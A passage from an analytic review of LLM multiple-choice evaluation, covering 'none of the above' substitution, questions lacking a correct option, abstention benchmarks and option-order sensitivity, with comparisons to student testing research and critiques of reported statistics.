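A much larger comparison found the opposite pattern. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave 12 models 2,576 questions from three medical sets, and mean accuracy fell from 82.3% with options to 50.9% without. Every model, including GPT-5.6 Luna, lost roughly 24 to 40 percentage points. MedGemma 4B and 27B, which Google specialised for medicine, lost the most.

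Some of this drop comes from questions that make little sense without their options. One stem in the set reads "In mandibular primary second molar the true statement is", and a model could complete it with many true statements that don't match the key. Grading also differed, because a language model compared each answer with the key. An outside expert, a veterinarian, agreed with 49 of 50 of its verdicts, which suggests the comparison is reliable, but a reasonable answer that differs from the key still counts as wrong.

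The choice of questions has a large effect too. *ROUNDS* (2026) tested seven models on five medical datasets, and every model scored lower without answer options on every dataset. Qwen3-4B lost 16.6 points on MedQA but 54 on a public set of dermatology cases. A single figure for how much models depend on answer options therefore means little without the questions and grading rules used.

### What the two designs can show about clinical reasoning

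When a model gives the right diagnosis without options, it can't have found it by elimination or by recognising it in a list, but it may have memorised the case. Nananukul and Kejriwal looked for signs of memorisation by showing models only the answer options and asking them to reconstruct the question. The best models succeeded on about a quarter of the items. Without options, the 12 models averaged 62.9% on the questions they could reconstruct and 48.4% on the rest. Familiarity may explain that gap, but easier questions are probably also easier to reconstruct.

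Unlike free-response questions, the NOTA substitution tests whether a model will reject a list of plausible but wrong treatments. This matters in practice because a doctor may ask a chatbot to choose between two diagnoses when the patient has a third. But a model could fail because it lacks knowledge, reasons incorrectly or tends to avoid choosing NOTA, and the score is the same in all three cases.

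Unlike these two designs, *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) examined the reasoning itself, by scoring the written justifications of ten models against those of an expert panel. Across 3,033 combinations of case and model, the reasoning and diagnosis scores always differed by less than three points. The authors conclude that this "rules out superficial pattern-matching diagnosis". That is too strong, because a model could reach a diagnosis by association and then write the textbook justification for it.

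Running both designs on the same clinician-checked items would help narrow down why accuracy drops. If a model names "Reassurance" when it sees no options, but picks an unnecessary treatment when NOTA replaces "Reassurance", it had the medical knowledge but failed to reject the listed options. If it can't name the answer without options, the options probably contributed to its original multiple-choice score.

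## "None of the above" as answer and as distractor, in people and in models

Students also lose marks when NOTA is the correct answer. Exam researchers have studied this for decades, and they usually test NOTA as a distractor too, which the main MMLU and medical experiments did not do. Reluctance to choose NOTA lowers a score when NOTA is correct but not when it is a distractor, so testing both conditions is more informative than testing only one.

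### How students respond to NOTA

*None of the Above, Less of the Right*, by Tam, Wu and colleagues, cites a 2014 experiment by DiBattista, Sinnige-Egger and Fortuna in which students' mean score fell from 0.614 to 0.418 when NOTA was the correct answer. This 32% relative drop is about the same as GPT-4o's on English MMLU, though the questions were different.

Pachai, in *Evaluating the use of 'none of the above' in multiple choice testing*, describes an experiment that tested "none of the above" (NOTA) as both the answer and a distractor on the same questions. The researchers wrote five versions of two psychology exams for a course with about 3,000 students a year. Each exam had five experimental questions. One, for example, asked which surrogate mother Harlow's infant monkeys became attached to, and the correct option was the one that gave the most contact comfort. Across the five versions,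 each question appeared once in its normal form, once with NOTA replacing the correct option, and once with NOTA replacing each of the three distractors. Students did significantly worse on these questions when NOTA replaced the correct option. NOTA was also a less effective distractor than a good ordinary one.

Little (2023), in *Does Using None-of-the-Above (NOTA) Hurt Students' Confidence?*, tested NOTA as a distractor. One trivia question asked for the currency of Korea, and in the NOTA version "none of the above" replaced "rupee" while the correct option, "won", stayed. In the first of two online experiments, people scored 53% with the NOTA distractor and 56% without it. In the second, they scored 64% and 68%. In two classroom experiments, scores were the same with and without it, at 68% in one and 66% in the other. None of the differences was statistically significant. However, *The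 effect of the number of distractors* (2021), based on 4,479 answers from students, found that students were more likely to answer correctly when a question had no NOTA option, so a NOTA distractor may lower scores slightly.

Researchers have several explanations for the larger fall when NOTA is correct. Frary (1995), in *More Multiple-choice Item Writing Do's And Don'ts*, points out that an uncertain student "cannot focus on a set of options that must contain the answer". A student who can't recall the capital of Australia may still recognise Canberra on seeing it. If Canberra isn't listed, that student can't be sure that Sydney is wrong.

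People also avoid NOTA when they know enough to choose it. In an experiment Little describes, people answered more questions correctly from memory, without any options, than when they saw options and NOTA was correct. On some questions, they must have rejected NOTA even though they could have recalled the answer. NOTA was correct on half of the questions that included it, and Little suggests that this unusually high share may have discouraged people from choosing it.

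Part of the effect may come from the format. *Multiple-choice test items with "none of the above" as an alternative*, a mathematical analysis of idealised tests, finds that such items are harder than regular items with the same content.

These researchers treat the fall as a property of the question and argue about whether it makes the question better or worse. None of them concludes that the students do not reason. The most extreme result comes from a question in Little's classroom experiments that had NOTA as its answer and particularly tempting distractors. Only 22% of one class and 7% of the other got it right, although students were about as confident as on the other questions. One question is not much evidence, but 7% is far below the 25% expected from guessing. When models scored that low, Sánchez Salido and colleagues took it as a sign that they rely on memorisation.

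The main objection to NOTA in exam research is nearly the reverse of the worry about models. Gross, quoted by Pachai, argued in 1994 that a correct NOTA option "rewards examinees with serious knowledge deficiencies or misinformation". A student who believes that Auckland is the capital of Australia will not find it among the options, so they will choose NOTA and get the mark. As a remedy, Pachai proposed offering students a bonus for also writing down the missing answer.

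People who can reason also lose accuracy when "none of the above" is the correct answer, so the loss alone is not enough to conclude that a model does not reason. The comparison with students doesn't show that models do reason, either. Teachers have plenty of other evidence that students reason, and most students have not seen the exam and its answers beforehand.

### Discrimination and reliability

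Exam researchers also ask whether a question separates strong students from weak ones. One measure is the discrimination index:

D = (U − L) / N

Researchers rank the test-takers by total score and compare the top 27% with the bottom 27%. D is (U − L) / N, where U is the number in the top group who answer the item correctly, L is the number in the bottom group who do, and N is the size of one group. If seven of the top eight test-takers and three of the bottom eight get an item right, D is (7 − 3) / 8 = 0.5. Tam and colleagues treat values of D above 0.20 as acceptable and above 0.30 to 0.40 as very good.

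The Kuder-Richardson Formula 20, or KR-20, measures whether the items in a test give consistent results:

KR-20 = k / (k − 1) × (1 − Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / σ²)

Here k is the number of items, pᵢ is the share of test-takers who get item i right, and σ² is the variance of their total scores. If success on one item were unrelated to success on another, the variance of the totals would equal the sum in the formula and KR-20 would be 0. When the same people do well on item after item, their totals spread further apart and KR-20 approaches 1. Researchers usually want a KR-20 of at least 0.70.

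NOTA seems to change discrimination and reliability much less than it changes difficulty. In a 1990 study by Rich and Johanson, the discrimination index was 0.584 for items without NOTA and 0.581 for items with it, while KR-20, a measure of reliability, was 0.828 without NOTA and 0.865 with it. NOTA was the answer in half of the items that included it and a distractor in the other half. Pachai, DiBattista and Kim (2015), in *A Systematic Assessment of 'None of the Above' on Multiple Choice Tests*, write that earlier studies commonly found no change in discrimination, whether NOTA was the answer or a distractor. *Which role play distractors in multiple-choice items*, which compared three versions of a test on 128 students, also found that NOTA made the test harder without significantly changing discrimination or reliability.

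Frary, however, recommends NOTA because it makes questions "harder and more discriminating", especially questions that require calculation. The mathematical analysis of idealised tests suggests a reason for the mixed findings. In a test that mixes regular and NOTA items, the regular items discriminate better unless they are in the minority. That makes sense because the index is based on total scores, which depend more on the more common type of item.

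This creates a problem for tests in which NOTA is always correct. If half the test-takers always choose NOTA on a ten-item test of this kind and the other half never do, every item has p = 0.5, and the sum of p(1 − p) across the items is 2.5. Every total score is either 10 or 0, so the variance is 25. KR-20 is then 10/9 × (1 − 2.5/25) = 1, and the discrimination index of every item is also 1. The test looks perfect on both measures, although it has measured only whether test-takers habitually choose NOTA.

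### Both conditions on the same models

In March 2025, Tam and colleagues tested both conditions on 28 language models, from ones small enough to run on a laptop to DeepSeek-V3. They used MMLU questions and asked every model to think step by step before answering. When NOTA was a distractor, it replaced one of the three original distractors, chosen at random.

| Model | Ordinary items | NOTA as answer | NOTA as distractor |
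|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.8% | 65.7% | 85.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.9% | 60.3% | 80.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.2% | 48.7% | 82.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.2% | 38.5% | 74.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 80.2% | 20.6% | 76.0% |
| Mean of 28 models | 73.8% | 35.0% | 67.4% |

The paper's text gives 90.1% for Gemini 1.5 Pro on ordinary items. When "none of the above" was the correct answer, 20 of the 28 models lost between 30 and 50 percentage points. Since all of them could work through the question before answering, an instruction to answer with a single letter can't be the only cause of the drops on MMLU.

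The paper concludes that models lack the "meta-cognitive ability" to evaluate all the options and reject them. But Claude 3 Haiku and Gemma 2 9B had the same score on ordinary items, and Haiku scored 18 points lower than Gemma when NOTA was correct, yet slightly higher when it was a distractor. A difference in how readily the two models choose NOTA would produce that pattern, which suggests that ability is not the only factor.

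Willingness to choose "none of the above" (NOTA) is only part of the explanation. When NOTA replaced a wrong option, all 28 models lost accuracy, by an average of 6.4 points. If a model had never chosen NOTA, its accuracy should have stayed the same or risen, because it would have had only two wrong options left to choose from. So the models probably chose NOTA on some questions where the correct answer was listed.

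The ranking of the models hardly changed when NOTA was a distractor. Their scores had a correlation of 0.98 with their ordinary scores, compared with 0.869 when NOTA was the answer. However, the ordinary scores ranged from 25% to 93%, and a wide range makes a high correlation easier to reach, so models of similar strength could still have changed places.

The discrimination index rose in all four of the paper's subject groups when NOTA was the answer, for instance from 0.374 to 0.469 in science and mathematics. KR-20 stayed at 0.93 or higher. Tam and colleagues take this as a sign that the altered test is still sound. They cite Rich and Johanson for the rise in discrimination, although the figures they quote from that study show no rise. High values on both measures show that the test ranks models consistently, but they don't identify the trait behind the ranking. Differences in willingness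 to choose NOTA would also produce high values, as in the example of the ten items.

The wording of the option also matters, as it did for GPT-5.2 on the medical cases. When NOTA was correct, Llama 3 8B chose it 32.3% of the time if the option read "None of the above" but only 13.4% if it read "Answer not found". For GPT-4o-mini, the same change in wording lowered the rate from 47.6% to 37.6%.

### Mathematics, ethics and the embryo

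As in the other MMLU experiment, the effect depended on the subject. Accuracy fell by 18% in college mathematics and 20% in high school mathematics, but by 66.3% in business ethics and 61.3% in questions on human aging. The abstract gives 48.1% for business ethics, and the paper does not explain the difference. The 66.3% may be a relative drop and the 48.1% a drop in points, since a fall of 48.1 points from a starting accuracy of about 73% would be a relative drop of 66%.

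Tam and colleagues also attribute this to the difference between calculating an answer and comparing options. GPT-4o-mini's confidence, measured by the probability it gave to the letter it chose, fits this explanation. When NOTA was the correct answer, the model's confidence rose slightly in college mathematics and fell in nearly every other subject, most of all in international law. In 1995, Frary similarly advised teachers to use NOTA for calculations but not for questions that ask for the best answer.

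Some questions that ask for a single fact still become ambiguous when their correct option is removed. One MMLU item asks for the name of an unborn vertebrate that has developed the basic structure of its kind. The options, in order of development, are a zygote, a blastocyst, an embryo and a fetus, and the last is correct. If NOTA replaces "a fetus", "an embryo" is the closest stage left, and a sensible test-taker might choose it as the best available answer.

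Tam and colleagues wrote guidelines to exclude such items. An item had to have one exact, verifiable answer, and its options could not form a sequence, such as needle sizes of 18, 20, 22 and 24 gauge. They left out MMLU's moral scenarios. GPT-4o then applied the guidelines to the other subjects, accepting on average 73% of the items in science and mathematics and about 50% in the social sciences.

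To check these labels, the researchers compared GPT-4o's decisions with human ones on 200 questions. They report 72.4% agreement and a Cohen's kappa of 0.82. At least one of these figures is wrong, because kappa can never be higher than the observed agreement. Kappa corrects agreement for chance in the same way that chance-corrected accuracy corrects a test score. If the agreement expected by chance is 50%, an observed agreement of 72.4% gives a kappa of about 0.45. If no agreement is expected by chance, kappa is 0.724.

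The error affects how far the screening can be trusted. If 72.4% is correct, GPT-4o and the human checkers disagreed on more than a quarter of the sample, and the final test probably still contains items like the one about the embryo. The problem can be large: the clinician in the medical study rejected about a third of the altered items. Defective items might explain part of the fall in business ethics scores, but they are less likely to explain the gap between Claude 3 Haiku and Gemma 2 9B, because both models answered the same questions.

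### Training a model to choose NOTA

The best evidence about willingness comes from Tam and colleagues, who trained Llama 3 8B on questions with NOTA options. Some training questions were ordinary, some had NOTA as the answer, and some had NOTA as a distractor. The model wrote eight replies to each question, and the researchers kept only those that got both right and wrong replies.

They then trained one copy of the model to imitate correct replies (supervised training) and another to make a correct reply more likely relative to an incorrect reply to the same question (preference training). For comparison, they trained a third copy on questions without NOTA. They tested all three on MMLU and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The table omits the supervised copy's result on GPQA, which falls between those of the other two copies in both NOTA conditions.

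| Test | Training | Ordinary items | NOTA as answer | NOTA as distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Without NOTA | 63.2% | 28.5% | 64.1% |
| MMLU | Supervised, with NOTA | 62.5% | 49.5% | 55.0% |
| MMLU | Preference, with NOTA | 63.6% | 57.7% | 54.7% |
| GPQA | Without NOTA | 31.3% | 18.2% | 39.0% |
| GPQA | Preference, with NOTA | 29.8% | 38.9% | 30.0% |

(The paper's conclusion presents the fall from 63.2% to 28.5% as its general result, but those scores belong to this one model. The mean fall over the 28 models was from 73.8% to 35.0%.)

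On MMLU, preference training raised the score with NOTA as the answer from 28.5% to 57.7%, but lowered the score with NOTA as a distractor from 64.1% to 54.7%. The model had become more likely to choose NOTA whether or not it was correct. Accuracy on ordinary items barely changed, so the model had not learned noticeably more about the subjects. Tam and colleagues observed that the copy trained without NOTA avoided the option. That copy did well with NOTA as a distractor because it was in effect choosing among three options instead of four.

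A change in how readily a model chooses NOTA can raise one score by much more than it lowers the other. Suppose a model can identify the right answer to 60% of the questions and can only guess on the rest. If it never chooses NOTA, it scores 0% when NOTA is the answer. When NOTA is a distractor, it scores 73%, which is the 60% plus a third of the other 40% from guessing. Now suppose that, with the same knowledge, it chooses NOTA whenever it can't identify a right answer among the options. It then scores 100% in the first condition and 60% in the second.

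A greater tendency to choose NOTA can explain almost the entire change on GPQA. Before preference training, the model failed to choose NOTA on 81.8% of the items where NOTA was correct. To raise its score from 18.2% to 38.9%, it had to switch about a quarter of those answers to NOTA. If it had also switched a random quarter of its answers to NOTA in the condition where NOTA was wrong, its accuracy there would have fallen from 39.0% to 29.1%, close to the actual 30.0%. The model's accuracy on these questions was low to begin with, and training seems to have made it choose NOTA more often without improving its ability to tell when NOTA is correct.

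Random switching does not explain the MMLU result. The model would have had to switch about 41% of its answers, and doing so at random would have cut its accuracy with NOTA as a distractor from 64.1% to 38%. The trained model scored 54.7%, so it switched mostly where its previous answer had been wrong. It may have become better at noticing that the right answer was missing. It may also have started to choose NOTA whenever it was unsure, like the made-up model. The researchers did not report how often each copy chose NOTA wrongly, which would help distinguish these explanations.

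Either way, the training result weakens Tam and colleagues' claim that a low NOTA score reveals a "fundamental limitation". About 13 hours of training on two consumer graphics cards reduced the gap between ordinary items and items with NOTA as the answer from 35 points to 6. Such brief training would probably not have fixed a deep inability to reason about the options, and the original 28.5% clearly understated what the model could do with the knowledge it had. But the result does not show that the model reasoned well before training. It still needed some way to tell which of its answers to abandon on MMLU, and it may have learned part of that ability during training.

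The size of the gain also depends on which model is used as the baseline. The copy trained without NOTA may have learned to avoid it even more strongly. Meta's released Llama 3 8B scored 31.2% with NOTA as the answer and 61.1% with NOTA as a distractor. Relative to that model, the gain was 26.5 points and the loss was 6.4 points.

### Direct answers and chain of thought in 2026

Tam and colleagues asked for chain of thought in their main experiment, so they could not show how much it helped. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, a study from November, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran both NOTA conditions with and without chain of thought. They tested six models with between 4 and 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on mathematical word problems from MathQA and school science questions from SciQ. In the distractor condition, they kept all the original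 options and added NOTA.

Six models, two sets and two ways of answering gave 24 comparisons for each condition. With NOTA as the answer, the median drop was 34.6 points, and all 24 drops were statistically significant. With NOTA as a distractor, the median drop was 1.2 points, and only three of the 24 changes were significant.

Wang and colleagues read the contrast as evidence that the models depend on seeing the correct option, which they regard as a sign of shortcuts based on remembered patterns among the options. But reluctance to choose NOTA would produce the same contrast. A model that never chose NOTA would lose no accuracy when it was added as a wrong option, and would get every question wrong when it was the correct answer. Students show a similar contrast, with scores that fall sharply when NOTA is correct and little or not at all when it is a wrong option. Wang and colleagues also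 don't describe screening the questions, so some of the altered items may have had a defensible second-best answer.

Chain of thought helped some models on MathQA. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the original problems from 38.6% to 83.3% and reduced the drop in accuracy when "none of the above" (NOTA) replaced the correct answer. OLMo 3 7B improved in both ways too. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the original problems rose from 54.2% to 69.5%, but it still dropped a lot when NOTA replaced the correct answer. A model can therefore get better at solving problems without getting much better at choosing NOTA when its solution is not among the options.

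On SciQ, the six models scored between 87% and 95% on the original questions without chain of thought, and adding chain of thought changed those scores by at most a few points. Accuracy still dropped markedly when NOTA was the answer. This drop is harder to explain by ignorance, since the models usually picked the right answer when it was listed. They may have recognised it but been unable to recall it, like the student who needs to see "Canberra", or they may have recalled it and still picked a listed option. Neither condition can distinguish between these two cases.

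The six models, released between July 2024 and November 2025, are also older and smaller than the leading models of late 2026. This part of the study included none of the largest commercial models. Newer models may make the opposite error and choose NOTA too readily, as Gemini 3.6 Flash did on the reading comprehension questions.

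## Questions with no correct option and no way to say so

A "none of the above" option lets a model reject the other answers without breaking the instructions. *Wait, that's not an option* (Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues, 2024) tested models without one. It gave them questions with two wrong options and the instruction "Respond solely with A or B", so a model could object only by disobeying.

The questions were simple additions, 400 MMLU items and 200 medical exam questions. One addition is 59 + 63, with 117 and 123 as the options. Each question came with one of three levels of warning. The easy level adds "The answer may not be in the options", the standard level adds nothing, and the hard level adds "You must choose exactly one option."

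The score is the share of questions on which a model either points out that no option is correct or gives the true answer (122 in this example). The researchers call this "reflective judgment". As a control, they asked each question with one correct and one wrong option.

### Ability and obedience

The addition questions are the most informative, because the control shows whether a model can do the sum. The table gives results for six of the models, which the researchers tested in August and September 2024.

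| Model | Accuracy with a correct option | Objects when warned | Objects with no warning | Objects when told to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 99% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 97.3% | 64.5% | 57.3% |
| o1-mini | 100% | 39.0% | 41.8% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 94.5% | 100% | 42.5% | 91.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

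GPT-4o picked the right sum every time it was listed, so weak arithmetic can't explain why, without a warning, it never objected when the sum was missing. One extra sentence in the prompt raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 0.1% to 99%, so it could evidently detect the missing sum but needed the prompt to allow that answer. For these two models, the score mostly measures how strictly they follow the instruction to answer "solely with A or B".

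Some of the other figures are questionable. Llama 3.1 405B objected more often when told it must choose than when told nothing, which is hard to explain. For GPT-4o mini, the main results give 58% with no warning, but a separate count in the paper's appendix implies about 11% in the same setting. For Llama 3.1 70B, the two figures are 60% and 16%.

The medical questions produced similarly low scores, so higher stakes did not seem to make the models more willing to object.

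### Before and after further training

Developers first train a base model to continue text, then train it further to follow instructions and write replies that people prefer. Góral and colleagues compared several models before and after this further training, and the base models usually objected more often. When the models were not warned that the options might all be wrong, the rate of objection fell from 99% to 16% for Qwen2-Math-7B, from 41% to 0% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 80% to 39% for Qwen2.5-14B.

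The paper concludes that training for helpfulness can impair critical judgment, but its results include exceptions. DeepSeekMath-7B fell from 92% to 12% after training on instructions, then rose to 100% after training on human preferences. On MMLU, the further-trained Qwen2.5-14B did better than its base model.

The scoring also favours base models. A base model has had little training in following instructions such as "solely with A or B", and "122" is a natural way to continue a text that asks for 59 + 63. That continuation counts as reflective judgment even if the model has ignored the options. In one printed reply, the base version of Qwen2-Math-7B notes that 122 is not listed, but then invents and answers more arithmetic questions. Part of the drop after training may come from models learning to follow the requested format.

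### Changing the instruction and the options

Small changes in wording had large effects on some models. Llama 3.1 405B objected 80% of the time on average across six versions of the instruction, such as "Pick A or B as the only answer", compared with 42.5% for the original wording. Claude 3 Haiku stayed below 1%. In another test, when the prompt contained no warning, dropping the instruction raised the rate of objections from 9% to 84%.

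Chain of thought also helped, with reported improvements of more than 85%, though it did not always change the final choice. Claude 3 Haiku calculated that 59 + 63 is 122 but then wrote "Therefore, the answer is B. 123". Llama 3.1 405B wrote that 122 was missing from the options, began to choose between 117 and 123, and stopped mid-sentence, probably because the researchers had limited replies to 128 tokens. If the grading counted unfinished replies like this one as objections, the reported benefit of chain of thought is overstated.

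The researchers also replaced the numbers with random nouns, such as "elephant" and "dolphin". GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku still picked one every time, while Llama 3.1 405B and the base Qwen2-Math-7B always objected. The simplest explanation for a model picking "dolphin" as the sum of two numbers is that it is following the instruction, since it is not recalling a memorised answer or confusing two similar values.

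### The same trick on people

Góral and colleagues gave 50 people a quiz of 30 additions, three of which had no correct option. The participants typed their answers into a text field, so they could object. They averaged 26.5 correct answers on the 27 ordinary questions, but 14 people missed all three trick questions. When asked for 6 + 8 with the options 15 and 16, some people answered "B", while others wrote "it's 14" or "?".

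The paper's other figures for this quiz are inconsistent. It reports that people spotted an average of 2.02 of the three trick questions, that 14 people spotted none and that 15 missed only one. But even if the other 21 people had spotted all three, the mean would be (15 × 2 + 21 × 3) / 50 = 1.86. The paper also says that over 80% of participants struggled with the trick questions. That figure seems to include everyone except the eight people with a perfect score on the whole quiz, so it may count some whose only mistakes were on ordinary additions.

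The researchers suspect that people pass this habit on to models when they rate replies for training. They checked 50 math examples from a public dataset of human preferences and found that over 40% of the preferred answers were wrong. In one example, the preferred reply solved 23z + 3 = 10 as z = 0.7 and the rejected one as roughly 2.6. The solution is about 0.30, so the rater also had no correct option. The researchers did not test whether such ratings make models less likely to object.

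### The least incorrect option

In 2024, Wang and colleagues suggested instead that a model ranks the options and picks the one that seems least incorrect, without judging it to be correct. To test this, they took the questions that each model had answered correctly whatever order the options were in, and turned each option into a true-or-false question.

On MMLU, Llama 3 70B accepted 97% of the correct options but rejected only 42% of the wrong ones. GPT-4o rejected 73% of the wrong ones. The models often accepted statements they had not chosen in the multiple-choice version. This fits the hypothesis, but a general tendency to answer "yes" would have a similar effect. A wrong statement may also look plausible when no better one appears beside it.

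Wang and colleagues then compared how confidently models accepted correct and wrong options. Average confidence in the wrong options was 84% to 99% of that in the correct ones. However, the averages include only cases where the model answered "yes", which pushes the ratio up. A model that accepted only one wrong option in a thousand could still have a ratio near 100%.

When no option was correct and the prompt allowed the reply "no answer", GPT-4o gave that reply about 60% of the time and GPT-4o mini about 33%. Otherwise, the models chose a wrong option.

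Two further experiments used questions that the models had first got wrong. When asked to select every option they considered correct, the models included the correct one in 79% to 94% of cases. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that the models rated the correct option as correct, but below their first choice. On MMLU, though, five of the seven models selected the correct option more often than their first choice. The results also don't show how often the models selected the other distractors, so a model that selected nearly every option would look the same.

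In the last experiment, meaningless characters replaced the wrong option that the model had first chosen. The models then switched to the correct option in 31% to 58% of cases. Three meaningful options remained, so guessing among them would succeed 33% of the time. The lower results are therefore no evidence that the correct option had been the model's close second choice.

The addition problems from Góral and colleagues count against the hypothesis, at least for numbers. A model that ranked wrong sums by their distance from 122 would always prefer 123 to 117. But Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B chose the nearer of two wrong sums only 53% to 55% of the time when the distances differed. Models may judge wrongness in some other way, and factual questions may work differently.

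### When the nearest option is a sensible answer

Choosing the least incorrect option can be a reasoned response. Exams often ask for the best answer, and a person who writes "A or B?" may have made a typo. The most helpful reply to the addition question would be that the sum is 122 and B is closest, but the instruction to answer "solely with A or B" rules that out. A reader can't tell from "B" alone whether the model noticed that neither option was correct.

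Researchers can find out by letting the model show its working and giving it a clear way to decline. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, did both. They deleted the correct option from 1,118 ten-option mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro and told models to answer ABSTAIN if no choice was correct. They also told models that a correct answer would earn 4 points, a wrong one −1 and abstaining 0. To separate ignorance from failure to object, they separately examined the questions that a model had answered correctly in all three runs with the correct option present.

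On those questions, GPT-5 still picked a wrong option 10.2% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 19.4% and GPT-4.1-nano 45.5%. Two replies from GPT-5-mini show how this can happen. In one, the model correctly calculated a sum as about 1.58198, then picked the closest choice, 1.618. In the other, it worked out that the answer was 3 and stated that 3 was missing. It then brought up a related problem whose answer is 6 and wrote that "the intended answer must be 6".

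Neither reply looks like recall of a memorised option. GPT-5-mini solved both problems, then assumed that the person who wrote the question had made a mistake. That would be reasonable if it had to choose, but the prompt had told it what to do when no option was correct. The 2025 study *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* describes a related failure, in which models kept recalculating to match a listed number when "something else" was correct.

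Choosing an option could still make sense under the scoring rule as a bet that the question-writer made a mistake. If p is the chance that the option will be marked correct, then with a 1-point penalty, choosing it raises the expected score when 4p − (1 − p) is above 0, or p is above 20%. The threshold is 11% with a 0.5-point penalty and 33% with a 2-point penalty. But GPT-5-mini's rate of wrong choices was about 13% under all three penalties, so its choices do not seem to have followed this calculation.

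The instruction mattered much more. When the prompt gave only the scoring rule, Gemini 3.0 Flash picked a wrong option on 31.2% of the questions it reliably solved. The rate fell to 9.1% when the prompt also mentioned that there might be no correct choice.

Kim and Jung also reused the 400 MMLU items from Góral and colleagues. They dropped 60 of them, 26 because of problems with the answer key and 34 because another option might be acceptable. GPT-5-mini still chose a wrong option 42.2% of the time on the remaining items that it reliably solved, compared with 12.8% in mathematics. The two sets differ in more than subject, but the gap fits the earlier NOTA results, in which models did best when they could calculate the answer.

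### Do newer models object more?

Questions can also be unanswerable because of a problem in the stem. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets of such questions, including ones with false premises or missing information. One question gives a drug's dose per kilogram and asks how much to give a dog, but omits the dog's weight. The benchmark's MMLU questions lack background information rather than the correct option, so the results are only indirect evidence of how models handle altered options.

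Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the versions without it. Their chains of thought often expressed doubt, but their final answers were definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally recognize whether a problem is solvable but fail to say so. Model size made almost no difference in AbstentionBench, whereas larger Llama models objected more to the impossible additions when warned. A prompt that described when to abstain helped both kinds of model.

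Later work suggests that training can change this behaviour. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) states its finding in its title, and *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) finds that one example is enough to change when a reasoning model abstains. NOTA training of Llama 3 8B also had a large effect and took little effort.

Models from different developers now vary widely in how often they reject questions that have no valid answer. Arena, a platform that compares AI models, describes BullshitBench v2, a set of 100 nonsense questions written in real technical vocabulary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly rejected 91% of them, GPT-5.4 48% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 37%. The earlier GPT-4o rejected 12%. More reasoning did not reliably help and made several model families worse. Eltahir and colleagues found a similar spread when they deleted the correct option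 and told models they could answer "none". Across 11 models, the rate of false answers ranged from 12% to 97.5%.

A high rate of abstention can also mislead. For *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) wrote 194 questions from Arctic research papers and gave eight recent models the option "I abstain from answering". They asked each question in two versions, one with the correct answer listed and one with another distractor in its place, and repeated both versions three times. Removing the correct answer raised abstention by only five percentage points on average. The increase was statistically significant for just two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra, at about 11 points each.

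These questions concern specialised findings that a model may never have learned, and a model that doesn't know the answer can't notice that the correct option is missing. ChatGPT Astra abstained on about 74% of the questions without a correct option, but it had also abstained on 63% of those with one.

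## Shuffling the order of the options

Shuffling keeps the correct option on the list, so a model's reluctance to choose NOTA or to disobey an instruction can't lower its score. The correct answer also stays the same for almost every item, except those with options such as "both A and B", which stop making sense when the other options move. A change in the model's answer is therefore easier to interpret than a drop in score after the NOTA substitution, though it still has several possible causes.

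### Favourable and unfavourable orders

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, tested GPT-4 and an older OpenAI model, InstructGPT, on five sets of questions with three to five options. They used the answer key to calculate how each model would score if the options in every question were in the order most favourable to the model, and if they were in the least favourable order.

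| Question set | GPT-4, original order | GPT-4, worst to best | InstructGPT, original order | InstructGPT, worst to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 84.3% | 71.7% to 94.6% | 72.3% | 48.3% to 91.4% |
| Logical deduction | 92.3% | 84.2% to 97.3% | 64.0% | 24.6% to 98.7% |
| Abstract algebra | 57.0% | 27.0% to 80.0% | 33.0% | 2.0% to 72.0% |
| High school chemistry | 71.9% | 48.3% to 90.1% | 44.8% | 16.3% to 82.8% |
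| Professional law | 66.1% | 53.4% to 78.2% | 48.6% | 23.7% to 74.3% |

The smallest gap is 13 points and the largest is 74, which matches the paper's reported range of about 13% to 75%. Adding solved examples to the prompt did not eliminate the gap. With one example, InstructGPT's accuracy on logical deduction still ranged from 16% to 97%.

The best score counts a question as correct if the model picks the correct option in any order, and the worst score counts it as wrong if the model picks a wrong option in any order. No single order of the test produces either score. Uncertainty alone can make the gap between them very large. If a model guessed at random each time it saw a three-option question, then over all six orders it would pick the correct option at least once on 91% of questions and every time on only 0.1%. The gap would be 91 points, even though the model's accuracy in any one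 order would be 33%.

A model's average score can also stay the same despite a large gap between its highest and lowest scores. GPT-4's score on abstract algebra ranged from 27% to 80% depending on the order of the options, but a majority vote over ten random orders gave 57%, the same as the original order.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka conjecture that order matters when a model is uncertain between its top two or three choices, because position can then determine which one it picks. For example, one question asks what most items in retail stores are even when they are on sale, and both models ranked "overpriced" and "expensive" highest. The gap also tended to be larger on sets where the models made more errors. When asked whether more than one choice could be highly probable, the models answered yes for over 94% of the questions on which their answers had changed. The paper doesn't report the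 rate for the other questions, so a general tendency to answer yes could explain part of that figure.

Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, found more direct evidence in 41 open models. They compared the probabilities of each model's two leading options in the original order. When they paired a question whose answer changed under reordering with one whose answer did not, the two probabilities were typically closer for the changed question in about 85% of pairs.

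### Letters and places

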